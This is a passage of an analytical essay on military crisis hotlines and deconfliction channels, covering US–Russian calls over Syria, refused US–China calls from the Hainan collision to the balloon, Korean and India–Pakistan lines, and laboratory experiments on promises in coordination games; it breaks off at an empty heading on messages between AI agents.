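An early failure occurred at al-Tanf in June 2016. Russian aircraft bombed the garrison there with cluster munitions a day after British special forces had visited it. American officers immediately used the line to ask the Russians to stop, but the aircraft struck again ninety minutes later, and their pilots ignored calls on the agreed emergency frequencies. By then Russian officers knew whom they were bombing, even if they had not known before, so the second strike is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

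Three months later, the Russians asked the coalition to halt an attack. On 17 September, American, British, Danish and Australian aircraft struck a camp near Deir ez-Zor that analysts had wrongly identified as an ISIS position. The people in it were probably fighting for the Syrian government. The coalition had called the Russians beforehand, the first time it had used the line to announce an imminent strike. But the caller said the target was nine kilometres south of the city's airfield instead of nine kilometres south of the city, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces*.

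The strikes began at 13:55. At 14:25 a Russian officer called Al Udeid, but he waited to speak to his usual contact instead of telling the American who answered that the bombs were hitting Syrian troops. He delivered the message 27 minutes later, and the strikes stopped at 14:56. Fifteen of the 37 strikes took place during the wait. These times come from the official investigation's summary, as quoted in KPBS's *Pentagon Finds Human Errors Led To Strikes On Syrian Government-Aligned Troops* (2016). (Air & Space Forces Magazine says the Russians called as soon as the attack began, which does not fit them.)

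CENTCOM's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016), a press release from the US command for the Middle East, attributes the delay to the Russians' decision to wait. Babb's *In Controversial Syria Strike, Critical Minutes Lost Sorting 'Cryptic' Phone Calls* (2016) reports a less flattering version, which the command's spokesman gave three days after the attack. The American who normally took the Russians' calls was not near the telephone, and whoever answered found the first call "cryptic". Both sides had come to depend on one familiar person, which may have made ordinary calls easier but in this case caused a delay of about half an hour.

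The coalition acted on the message within four minutes of receiving it. Believing the caller required very little trust. The Russians had good reason to protect Syrian troops but little reason to protect ISIS, which was fighting their ally, and if they were lying, the coalition could resume the attack later. An American analyst had also objected before the strike that the camp had a tank and so could not belong to ISIS.

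Richard Coe, the air force general who investigated the strikes, said they would have continued if the Russians had not called. Dawn's *Big blunders behind botched US-led strike in Syria in September* quotes him calling the delay a "missed opportunity" to limit the damage. His judgement is unusually good evidence that a crisis channel prevented harm, because the aircraft were still attacking when the message came and stopped because of it.

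After the call, the Syrian government was still not persuaded that the attack had been an accident. President Bashar al-Assad said, "You don't commit a mistake for more than one hour." The wrong location cannot have made an accident easier to believe, since a deliberate attacker might have sent one too. Within two days the Syrian army, which had already broken the ceasefire, declared it over. The number of dead also remained in dispute. Investigators could confirm 15 from overhead imagery, Syria claimed 62, and a monitoring group counted 84.

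The remedy was for officers on both sides to give urgent information to whoever answered the telephone. Pellerin reports in *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation* that by November Coe said the coalition had already improved its use of the line.

### Two suspensions in 2017

On 7 April 2017 American ships fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, a Syrian air base that Washington blamed for a chemical attack three days earlier. The Pentagon said American officers had warned the Russians in advance over the deconfliction line. The warning risked some of the surprise, because the Russians could have passed it to the Syrians, but Washington evidently accepted that risk to avoid killing Russians.

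TASS's *Moscow suspends US-Russian memorandum on flight safety over Syria* quotes a Russian Foreign Ministry statement that called the strike reckless and the chemical attack a pretext. The statement mentions no Russian casualties and does not complain that the warning was false or late. *Russian MoD Suspends Deconfliction Channel With US on Syria Flights* (2017) reported that the Russian Defence Ministry summoned an American military attaché and suspended the arrangement from the next day.

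Three days after the strike, a US Central Command spokesman said that his colleagues had "continued to deconflict as necessary with the Russians". He told The Washington Times (2017) that officers on the two sides had used the line for a scheduled teleconference the day after the strike, but he refused to discuss its current status and said it was not the only means available. The officers may therefore have been using another route, in which case the suspension was real but not very important.

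It is also unclear when the suspension ended. *Russia Restores Syria Flight Safety Memorandum with the US* (Rojkes Dombe, 2017) cites a Russian newspaper report from April that Moscow had already restored the memorandum at the request of US Secretary of State Rex Tillerson. On 6 May, however, the Russian Defence Ministry said that Dunford and Gerasimov had confirmed that they were ready to resume their obligations "in full", according to TASS. The phrase suggests that the two sides had been observing some of those obligations all along. Moscow could punish Washington publicly by suspending the memorandum while its officers kept most of the benefit.

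A more dangerous test came in mid-June, when Syrian government forces attacked a town near Tabqa held by the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), the Kurdish and Arab alliance that the United States supported. The coalition sent aircraft overhead as a show of force and used the line to ask the Russians to calm the situation, but the attack continued. A few hours later, a Syrian Su-22 dropped bombs near SDF fighters, and an American jet shot it down. The pilots of two Russian jets watched from above, and an American F-22 flew above them.

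Russia's Defence Ministry claimed that the coalition had not used the line. Both accounts may be accurate, if the Americans called about the fighting on the ground but did not call again about the jet. Each side could presumably have checked its own records, but neither published any. Moscow suspended the memorandum again and announced that its air defences would track and target coalition aircraft west of the Euphrates.

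The Americans kept flying there and talking to the Russians, who did not fire. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the coalition, told Reuters in August that the Russians had been "nothing but professional, cordial and disciplined". The private calls may have contradicted the public threat, but no transcript is available to confirm it. Alternatively, the Americans may have kept flying because they thought Russia would not risk a war over a Syrian aircraft, regardless of what its officers said on the calls.

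### Townsend, Surovikin and the river

Townsend had already received a private threat that year. Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, who then commanded Russian forces in Syria, called him one night to say the Americans must leave al-Tanf within 48 hours or Russia would attack. Townsend replied, "Are we going to talk or are we going to fight?" If they were going to fight, he said, he would hang up and tell his garrison to prepare. Zarudnitsky said he preferred to talk, and no attack followed.

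Robert Hamilton tells this story in *The Weirdest War*, a 2022 essay for the Stanley Center. The interpreter that night was a young airman on duty in Qatar. Townsend decided he needed interpreters in the same room, where they could mute the telephone and discuss what the Russians meant. Hamilton, an army colonel, became the first head of the resulting ground cell in Kuwait.

Zarudnitsky's successor, Colonel General Sergei Surovikin, called Townsend to give routine notice of an offensive to free Deir ez-Zor from ISIS. In the same call, he asked for an exclusive zone on the American side of the Euphrates, 130 kilometres long and 30 deep. He said Russian special forces were already there and warned the Americans and the SDF to stay away.

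Townsend acknowledged the offensive and ignored the request. He could use the news of the offensive without accepting the request, since Russia gained nothing by hiding a large offensive but might gain territory by exaggerating where its troops were. The United States also wanted the SDF to advance down the same bank. In later calls the Russians kept bringing up the zone, and the Americans kept replying that the river was the agreed boundary.

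When the SDF began its advance in early September, the Russians started using notifications to apply pressure. They called or emailed to say they intended to strike ISIS in a particular area. The Americans replied that the SDF and American forces were there and asked them to cancel. The Russians usually fired anyway, dropping shells or missiles just in front of the SDF. Hamilton's colleagues called these "dirt strikes" and thought they were meant to stop the advance. The reason given in the messages was probably false, but the warning of where the shells would land was real. The SDF could therefore tell where to stop, which was apparently what the Russians wanted.

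On 16 September Russian aircraft struck an SDF position and injured six fighters, according to the SDF. American officers had used the line to try to stop the attack, but failed. The coalition said Russia had known that the SDF and coalition advisers were there, which a Russian military spokesman denied. That night Gerasimov told Dunford by telephone that Russian aircraft had chased ISIS fighters across the river and struck close enough to injure SDF troops. *US and Russian Operational Commanders Will Utilize De-Confliction Line in Eastern Syria* (Kelly, 2017) attributes this account of the call to Dunford's spokesman. If the spokesman was right, Gerasimov was more candid in private than his ministry was in public, though he still presented the injuries as accidental. The two generals agreed that their commanders in the region should talk directly.

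The public quarrel continued that month. Moscow accused the United States of giving militants the information they used to surround a Russian military police unit, according to Meduza's *Russian and American troops are coming face to face in Syria* (2017). In Equipo Nizkor's *Diplomat says Russia-US contacts on Deir ez-Zor continue*, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov complained that Washington had not answered questions about where its special forces were, but said that contacts over Deir ez-Zor continued.

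Officers from the two sides met in Amman, Jordan, in mid-September. Russian and Syrian government forces had crossed the Euphrates the night before, so that any new boundary would have to allow for them. The delegations agreed to let those forces stay in a small area on the east bank. At a second meeting a few weeks later, they extended the river boundary to Iraq and allowed each side's aircraft to cross it with prior notice.

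Neither government formally approved the second agreement while Hamilton was in post. American government lawyers objected to a few words, and the Russian headquarters never raised it again. Hamilton says both sides generally respected it anyway. But Weiss and Ng report that in late 2017, by the coalition's count, Russian and Syrian aircraft crossed to the east six to eight times a day, or in about a tenth of all flights. A Russian attack jet nearly collided with an American F-22. A coalition spokesman said American pilots found it hard to tell whether the Russians were testing them, baiting them or making honest mistakes.

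### The attack near Khasham

On the night of 7 February 2018, about 500 fighters attacked an outpost at a former Conoco plant near the village of Khasham, where American special forces were working with the SDF. The attackers included Syrian soldiers and militiamen, as well as Russian speakers who reportedly belonged to Wagner, a private military company controlled by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. They had set out from the small area on the east bank that the officers had agreed on in Amman.

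American officers warned the Russians repeatedly over the line. The Russians denied any connection with the Russian speakers, and further calls during the battle did not stop it. The Pentagon said it had also notified the Russians of its counterattack, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Says It Notified Russia Before Massive Attack On Pro-Syria Forces*. US Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered Dunford to have the attacking force "annihilated", and American aircraft and gunships killed many of the attackers. Mike Pompeo, then CIA director, later told senators that "a couple hundred Russians were killed". The Russian Defense Ministry said none of its soldiers had been in the area.

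It is still unclear whether the duty officers' denial was true, and they may not have known themselves. Wagner may have launched the attack without properly informing the Russian military, with which Prigozhin was reportedly competing for state contracts. But intercepted communications reportedly show him telling senior officials in Moscow and Damascus that an unnamed Russian minister had approved the attack.

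The denial helped the Americans even if it was false. Once Russian commanders had said the attackers were not theirs, they could not easily defend them or retaliate for their deaths, so the Americans could strike with less fear of starting a war with Russia. *What is the US-Russian hotline being used as possible Syria strike looms?* (Turnham, 2018) reports American officials' claim that, because of the line, there had never been a chance of direct conflict between the two countries' regular forces. That probably gives the line too much credit, since nobody can know how Moscow would have reacted if the dead had been soldiers. The calls did not prevent the battle, though they may have kept it from spreading.

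The following month Russian mercenaries again moved towards the Americans' partners east of the river. Dunford spoke to Gerasimov, and Mattis then said the group had pulled back at Russia's direction. By then, at least, Moscow could control the mercenaries when it wanted to. This makes the earlier denial look less credible, although the Russian military may have tightened its control after the heavy losses in February.

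### Why the line worked better in the air

No American and Russian warplanes shot each other down or collided over Syria, although the line handled thousands of calls about situations in which they could have. Hamilton thinks air operations were easier to keep apart than ground operations because both countries could see nearly every aircraft on radar and only a few air forces were flying. On the ground there were dozens of armed groups, some of which changed sides, and nobody knew where they all were. A Russian officer could answer for his own side's flight plans, but he might not control a militia that he had promised would stay west of a river, and he could blame somebody else if it crossed.

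The line therefore worked well for keeping aircraft apart but did little to establish who was responsible for proxies. Better communications would not have fixed this, because the Americans needed the Russians either to accept responsibility for particular groups in advance or to leave the Americans free to attack them. By early 2018 the Americans had something close to that freedom. A US envoy later summarised the message about the Euphrates as "If you cross that river, we'll kill you."

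That threat complicates any claim that the line succeeded. Hamilton credits American willingness to fight with restraining the Russians at important moments, as do Weiss and Ng. Radar would also have prevented some collisions without any calls. The line probably mattered most when both sides wanted to avoid each other but lacked a particular fact, such as whose troops were in a camp, and least when Russian commanders already had the fact and wanted the confrontation.

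The line may even have encouraged some dangerous behaviour. Weiss and Ng report that Russian forces often created risks to make the Americans take a call or hold a meeting, or to get an agreement changed in Russia's favour. Hamilton gives the river crossing before the Amman talks as an example. A commander who wants talks has a reason to provoke the other side if provocations reliably lead to talks. The Americans could have refused to talk afterwards, but they would then have lost their means of preventing the next accident.

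Most of this record comes from American officers, who chose what to tell reporters and had an interest in seeming both careful and firm. Russian officials have mainly left short statements, which support the basic claim that the line was useful. After one videoconference with the Americans, the Russian Defence Ministry reported no serious incidents between the two air forces and called the communication channels efficient and reliable. In April 2018, as Washington prepared another missile strike on Syria, the Kremlin's spokesman said that "this line exists, and it is active", and the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reported that Moscow was pressing for the target coordinates so it could move its people. But there is no Russian equivalent of Hamilton's memoir, so Surovikin's view of Townsend's honesty is unknown.

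### Flares, and the fall of Assad

American commanders again complained of deliberate breaches in 2023. In July Lieutenant General Alexus Grynkewich, then the American air commander for the region, accused Russian pilots of dropping parachute flares in front of American drones over Syria. Later that month a flare damaged a drone's propeller. Rear Admiral Oleg Gurinov, a Russian officer in Syria, accused the coalition of breaking the flight rules with its own drones. Russian pilots have less reason to keep their distance from a drone than from a crewed aircraft, because they can harass it at little risk to themselves and without killing an American.

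The line was still in use in early December 2024, as rebels advanced against Assad. The Pentagon's spokesman said the coalition's commander had used it because American and Russian forces were operating fairly close together, but he gave no details of the conversation (Meduza, *Pentagon says it used military hotline with Russia to communicate about developments*, 2024). Assad fell within a week, and American forces have since withdrawn from Syria. It is unclear whether the line is still staffed. The two militaries have much less to discuss now that there is no American garrison to protect.

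## Calls refused and lines cut

A few hours before President Joe Biden left Washington for Kyiv in February 2023, the White House told the Kremlin about the visit "for deconfliction purposes", according to his national security adviser. The same month, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart about a balloon. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* reports both episodes. The United States was arming Ukraine against Russia and had no comparable conflict with China, so hostility alone does not predict which rivals will take each other's calls.

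### From the Hainan collision to the balloon

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese navy fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died. The American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China held them for 11 days.

Washington and Beijing had announced a secure telephone link between their presidents three years before the mid-air collision, but after it the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, couldn't even reach the foreign ministry. He recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* that officials there "weren't accepting any phone calls from us". Another American diplomat, in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), attributes the silence more to absence than to a deliberate snub. The ministry apparently had no round-the-clock operations centre, and most senior leaders, including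 President Jiang Zemin, were out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, say the ministry was silent for 12 hours, while Pacific Forum says China answered no calls for 24.

It is unclear whether President George W. Bush tried the hotline. Michael Green, who worked on Asia policy in his White House, told The Christian Science Monitor that Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang. But Cole (2001) reported that month in *China* that Bush had decided not to telephone, because after a call Jiang could not have backed down without seeming to give in to pressure. Digital Journal also reports that Bush and his aides thought a hotline call premature. Neither Cole nor Digital Journal is a strong source, but Green was speaking 22 years later.

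The two governments argued in public instead. China's foreign ministry said the EP-3 had "suddenly turned" towards the fighters. Admiral Dennis Blair, the American commander in the Pacific, replied that such large, slow aircraft fly straight and level, and that American officials had already protested to China about its pilots' dangerous flying. Jiang demanded that the United States accept full responsibility and stop its reconnaissance flights along China's coast. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) identifies the apparent turning point as a private letter from Secretary of State Colin Powell to Vice Premier Qian Qichen, sent through the Chinese ambassador on 4 April. Powell and Qian had met in Washington less than two weeks before.

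In 2008 the US and Chinese defence ministries agreed to set up their own telephone link. It was in place when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, but Freeman and McFarland say neither the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, nor the top US general, Mark Milley, could reach his Chinese counterpart.

*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists eight Chinese responses to the visit. China cancelled a talk between regional commanders, the two countries' defence policy talks and the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. It also suspended cooperation on migration, legal assistance, crime, drugs and climate change. In China Daily, a defence ministry spokesman called these measures a "necessary warning". The telephone link is not on the list, and Beijing could decline calls without suspending it. Some later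 reports say that Beijing suspended a hotline, though. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW* (2022) translates the first item as a phone call between the commanders, which may explain the confusion.

On 4 February 2023 an American warplane shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon told the South China Morning Post that it had immediately requested a secure call between Austin and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China, which called the balloon a civilian airship, refused. *China rejects US call for phone talks* (Mo, 2023) quotes its defence ministry as saying that by using force the United States "did not create the due atmosphere" for a conversation.

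The rules of the line allowed this refusal. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015) makes use of the line voluntary. A side that wants a call normally gives 48 hours' notice, though it can skip this in a crisis, and the other side should accept or decline in writing within 24 hours. The two sides were also supposed to review all proposed calls once a year at the defence policy talks, which China had cancelled in August as punishment over a separate dispute.

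### The restoration since 2023

Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to reopen military contacts in November 2023. Defence officials met at the Pentagon the following January. The Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* calls this the first formal in-person meeting between the two militaries in four years. The U.S. Department of Defense records that talks under the 1998 agreement took place in Honolulu that April. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* describes contact over the restored hotline as limited, so officials have evidently found it easier to revive meetings than calls.

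The Chinese and US militaries' working group on crisis communication and prevention met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026. China's defence ministry counts this as the group's fourth meeting, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, though UA.News calls it the first. The first meeting took place by video on 28–29 October 2020, according to the American announcement (Defense-Aerospace, 2020). There, the two sides agreed on the importance of establishing mechanisms for timely communication in a crisis. At the 2026 meeting, they recognised the importance of developing practical communication mechanisms.

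Both governments have given some signs of wanting more than this. China's foreign ministry said in September that the two countries would speed up work on a memorandum about crisis communication. In July Smith, an American defence official, said in *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy* that Washington was repairing a "once-broken" channel and wanted communication to endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics". Xi called on 19 November for regular crisis communication mechanisms and for dialogue to stay open at all levels, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But both governments made these statements while relations were improving, and the line failed before when relations were getting worse.

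### Why the 1998 agreement did less

American officials used the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement with the Soviet Union as a model when they negotiated the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement with China in the 1990s. They copied its yearly consultations, which the two sides take turns hosting and keep confidential. They avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because it recalled the Cold War, according to a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

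| | US–Soviet agreement, 1972 | US–China agreement, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Navy leaders, on behalf of the president and the premier | The two defence ministries |
| Rules of conduct | In the agreement itself | Added in 2014 and 2015 |
| Signals between ships | Created in the first year | Taken from a regional code introduced in 2000 |
| Law of the sea | Mostly shared views | Opposed views on military activity within 200 nautical miles of a coast |
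| Ships causing most trouble | Warships | Civilian ships and vessels of other agencies, at least from 2005 to 2009 |
| Interruptions | One six-month delay during the Cold War, in 1985 | China cancelled the meetings in August 2022 |

The legal disagreement is probably the most important difference. A coastal state controls the resources in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from shore. The United States thinks foreign forces are allowed to gather intelligence there, while China considers this hostile. At reviews, American officers therefore want to discuss how a Chinese pilot intercepted their aircraft, while Chinese officers want to discuss why the aircraft was there. Moscow and Washington had a similar quarrel over the Black Sea, but they resolved it within two years, partly because both navies wanted to sail freely near other countries' coasts.

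Pedrozo, who advised the Pentagon during the negotiations with China, says Chinese delegates repeatedly used the meetings to object to American arms sales to Taiwan and to military activity in the zone. These objections clearly took the talks beyond their narrow subject, though the complaint about the zone was partly relevant, since most of the dangerous encounters happened there. Pedrozo thought in 2012 that China might change its view of the law as its navy expanded. It had not done so by November 2025, when the Chinese navy condemned American patrols in its statement on that month's talks, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*.

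An agreement between two militaries also does little to restrain ships that belong to neither. In March 2009, Chinese government vessels directed two cargo ships against the USNS *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship. The cargo ships' crews tried to snag a cable the *Impeccable* was towing, then stopped their ships in its path. The Americans later had the same problem with militias in Syria.

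The Naval Institute article argues that publicity has made violations harder to admit. During the Cold War, the US Navy stamped its documents for the reviews "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", and a Soviet admiral once admitted at a review that a pilot had broken the rules and would be punished. The US and China are now more likely to learn of an alleged violation from social media, and a Chinese admiral could hardly make such an admission after millions of people had watched a video of the incident.

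The same article argues that an agreement between ministries carries too little weight in China to bind the central government. This seems less convincing, because governments can also interrupt agreements that their leaders have approved. US defense secretary Caspar Weinberger caused the 1985 delay after an American major was killed in East Germany.

None of these critics counts incidents under the 1998 agreement, so the judgement that it did less rests mostly on expert opinion. Pedrozo reports that Chinese air force interceptions became much safer after 2001. Officers from the two sides had discussed the Hainan collision under the agreement in September and December of that year, but he does not credit the talks with the improvement. By 2023 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who was about to take over American forces in the Pacific, believed that Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive. If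 he was right, better meetings would have achieved little, as with the Russian passes after 2014.

### Korea, India and Pakistan

North Korea cut all its official lines to the South in June 2020, after threats over leaflets activists were sending across the border. The two sides reopened them on 27 July 2021, after three months of letters between their leaders. The South's presidential office called this a first step towards restoring trust, according to TRT World's *Koreas restore cross border communications, seek improved ties*. About two weeks later the North stopped answering because of military drills by the South and the United States. It answered again that October, three days after announcing a missile test, according to TRT World's *Two Koreas restore hotline despite North's missile tests*.

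The lines went silent again during Yoon Suk Yeol's presidency and had not reopened by October 2026, according to Anews' *South Korea vows continued efforts to resume inter-Korean dialogue* (2026). His successor, Lee Jae Myung, has tried to restore them since taking office in June 2025. He said the effort might feel like "shouting into an echoless void", quoted in Daily Maverick's *South Korea to revive stalled rail project* (2026).

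Both Koreas have treated an open line as a sign of good relations, so the North can withdraw it whenever relations are bad, which is when a border accident would be most dangerous. On 21 September 2026 a mine wounded three South Korean soldiers in the demilitarized zone. The South and the UN Command concluded that the North had planted it deliberately, and the North called their findings fabricated, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *UN urges inter-Korean hotline revival as DMZ tensions grow*. Officers could have used a working line to warn each other about patrols and mines, though it probably would not have settled who was telling the truth.

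North and South Korea can still coordinate a little without a hotline. Báo Mới's *Hàn Quốc kêu gọi Triều Tiên khôi phục liên lạc quân sự* notes that when Seoul switched off its propaganda loudspeakers in June 2025, Pyongyang did the same. Each could hear whether the other had stopped, so neither had to trust the other's promise.

India and Pakistan used a crisis line during fighting. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and the two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery attacks for four days. On the afternoon of 10 May, Pakistan's director general of military operations called his Indian counterpart. According to India's foreign secretary, they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Indian time. The line had not prevented the fighting, and it may not have caused the ceasefire, because American officials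 had been pressing both governments to stop. Pakistan credited American mediation, while India insisted that the two militaries had agreed to the ceasefire directly. But someone still had to set a time and pass it to both armies, and these two officers had the authority to do so.

### Why a government might not answer

A government can refuse calls or suspend channels to punish the other side or to gain bargaining power. The official Chinese statements of 2022 and 2023 support this reading, since they presented the cancelled talks as a warning and blamed the refused call on American conduct. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) also describes a Chinese history of suspending crisis channels. Freeman and McFarland add that Chinese strategists see crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassuring call might waste. Beijing has often been willing to negotiate new lines after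 a crisis, as when it began talks on the presidential link after the 1996 Taiwan Strait confrontation. Agreeing to a line can repair relations even if nobody later uses it.

Another explanation is that Beijing thinks the lines encourage the behaviour it wants to stop. On this view, a crisis line is like a seatbelt that makes a speeding driver feel safe enough to go faster, and rules for safe encounters imply that American aircraft have a right to be there. Freeman and McFarland attribute this argument to Chinese leaders, citing expert assessments, and unnamed Chinese sources told reporters something similar after the balloon incident.

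The argument can hold even if a line prevents accidents. Suppose American aircraft fly 100 patrols a year near China, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident. China counts every patrol as a loss of 1 and every accident as a loss of 500, so its expected loss is 100 + 0.1 × 500 = 150 a year. A line that halves the risk reduces this loss to 125 if the number of patrols stays the same. But China's expected loss per patrol is still 1.25, so China is worse off than before if the Americans respond by flying more than 120 patrols a year. With 130 patrols, its expected loss is 162.5, although the expected number of accidents has fallen from 0.1 to 0.065.

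American patrols probably don't respond this strongly. Green describes the flights as something "we are already doing", and the United States has kept up its patrols through years of unanswered calls. Comparing the number of patrols in periods with and without working lines would be a better test. The Chinese military's public position is also more mixed than the seatbelt argument suggests. In its statement on the May 2026 maritime talks, reported in Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026), it agreed that communication helps crews avoid misperception, and then condemned "close-in reconnaissance".

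The silence may also have no strategic purpose. Freeman and McFarland say that lower-ranking Chinese officials risk accusations of foreign influence if they deal directly with another government, so nobody wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. Victor Cha, a former White House official, told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody in the Chinese military wants to take bad news to the top. This explanation fits the empty ministry of 2001 well, but it fits the balloon incident less well because the defence ministry did respond, with a refusal.

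Finally, the two governments may disagree about what counts as a crisis. In autumn 2020, China feared an attack, and Milley used the defence telephone link to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Donald Trump was not about to start a military confrontation before the election. China appeared to welcome the call, which was an unusual success for a reassurance message. According to Freeman and McFarland, unofficial contacts between the two countries had helped by telling the Pentagon what China was worried about. In 2023, the balloon was already down and nobody was still in danger, so Wei lost little by refusing to talk.

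These explanations call for different remedies. Freeman and McFarland discuss a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, for a text-only line on which a junior officer could acknowledge a message without formally replying. This might help if officials lack authority to speak, but not if leaders want Washington to worry. In that case, a better precedent may be the quiet talks that American and Chinese diplomats held from the 1950s until 1971, though their governments did not recognise each other. The talks were reportedly little more than shouting matches, but neither government gained much attention by walking out.

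### What the cases can show

Governments and reporters notice some calls more than others. Officials who ran the Moscow–Washington hotline had reason to remember its successes, and Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises". With China, failures may get more attention, since the refused balloon call was in the news within days, while Milley's successful call became public only the year after he made it.

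The more serious problem is that rivals choose whether to build a hotline. Suppose ten pairs of rivals want restraint and settle 90 percent of their crises without fighting, while ten other pairs want it less and settle 60 percent. If only the restrained pairs build hotlines, pairs with a hotline will have the more peaceful record even if the hotlines do nothing. The famous cases provide no comparison group for detecting the mistake of crediting the hotlines, because historians of hotlines study rivals that had one.

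Washington and Beijing built several lines without agreeing on what they were for, and these lines often failed. This suggests that a shared wish to use a line matters more than the equipment. A line can still help when both sides want to use it. For example, the pilots over Deir ez-Zor stopped bombing because of a telephone call.

Suspensions allow a closer comparison because the rivals stay the same. Researchers could count dangerous encounters between American and Chinese aircraft before China cancelled talks in August 2022, during the break, and after the talks resumed. However, China cancelled them because of Taiwan, and that dispute may also have changed its pilots' orders. An accidental break, such as a cut cable, would be a cleaner test because neither government chose it, but only if a crisis began before someone repaired the cable.

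## Experiments with people and with AI agents

Unlike historians, experimenters can choose which rivals have a crisis channel, at least in simple games. They can let some pairs exchange messages and keep others silent, set the rewards so that everyone knows how much a player would gain by lying, and repeat the game hundreds of times.

### Promises between strangers

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, had paired players each choose between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option paid 800 points whatever the other player did. The risky one paid 1,000 points if both players chose it and nothing if only one did. Charness reports the results for the last 11 of 22 rounds. Without messages, the two players never both chose the risky option. Both chose it 53 percent of the time when one player could send a message first, and 90 percent of the time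 when both could.

Cooper and colleagues found that in games that included a cooperative strategy, one-way messages improved the results, but two-way messages did not always reduce the number of failures.

Players had little reason to lie when the safe option paid 800 points whatever the other player did. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), whose experiment Charness also describes, changed the safe option to pay 900 points if the other player took the risk and 700 if he didn't. As in Aumann's objection, a player now wanted his partner to take the risk whatever he planned himself. When both players had announced the risky option, they chose it only 50 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent when the same researchers ran the game with the fixed 800-point payoff. Players still took the risk more often with messages (42 percent of cases) than without them (19 percent).

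Charness tested the objection with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all students, who earned about ten dollars each. They played ten rounds in small groups, with an anonymous partner drawn at random each time. One player in each pair marked on a form which option he intended to play, and the other read the form before choosing.

In military terms, the options were to stand down or to stay on alert. In one version, both players earned 90 pesetas if both stood down and 70 if both stayed on alert. If only one stood down, he got 10 and the other got 80. Charness ran this version three ways. In one, everyone knew that the sender had made his choice before writing the message.

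| Order of events | Both stood down | Only one stood down | Both stayed on alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 13% | 44% | 43% |
| Sender decided, then sent a message | 38% | 18% | 44% |
| Sender sent a message, then decided | 88% | 9% | 3% |

Senders who had not yet decided what to do nearly always promised to stand down, and nearly always did. Most receivers believed them. Another version used the riskier payoffs of the military standoff discussed earlier, multiplied by ten. Even there, both players stood down in 77 of 90 encounters (86 percent) with messages, compared with 17 percent without them.

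When the sender had already decided, results varied widely between groups. After a promise to stand down, players in one group of six stood down 60 times out of 60, while those in another did so 3 times out of 46. The payoffs and rules were the same, so the difference probably came from what players in each group had learned to expect of each other. With only six groups, results in this condition did not differ significantly from those without messages on Charness's strictest statistical test.

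In a real crisis, the receiver rarely knows whether the caller has already decided. These results suggest that a proposal for mutual restraint is more useful if it arrives while the other government is visibly still debating.

Charness also had some participants play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 encounters and kept the promise in 7. Receivers cooperated after only 6 of the 71 promises. The forms were the same as in the other games, so reluctance to break a written promise can't explain why promises worked so well in those games.

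People in these experiments therefore paid attention to incentives, although they were more trusting than strict theory predicts. In the flight-plan problem, unlike in these games, a liar endangers his own aircraft, so messages about routes should be easier to believe than the promises Charness's students exchanged.

### Habits carried over from another game

Players in these experiments had only one game to think about, whereas officers on a deconfliction line work amid a wider dispute. Bednar, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games*, had people play two different games at the same time, each with a different opponent. Participants' strategies in one game, and how well they did, depended on which other game they were playing. A player who thought only about incentives and the opponents' character would have treated the games separately,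 because one opponent's behaviour revealed little about the other.

The published version of the study reports that the usual strategies in games with more settled outcomes tended to spread to games with less settled ones, but not the other way round. The researchers measured how settled each game was by its entropy. In a game with four possible outcomes, entropy is zero bits when every pair reaches the same outcome and two bits when all four are equally common.

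People might therefore distrust what they hear on a crisis channel without ever concluding that the other side is dishonest on it. An officer who spends most of his day responding to hostile moves may, out of habit, treat a routine call as another hostile move.

If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, a channel with a settled routine should resist such habits better than a new or rarely used one. Ten calls a day over Syria would then have helped protect the line, and a hotline that leaders use once in several years would be more vulnerable. This is a considerable extrapolation, because the study tested strategies, not whether people believed messages. Rivals also face the same opponent in every dispute, so distrust has more ways to spread than it did between strangers.

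### Messages between AI agents

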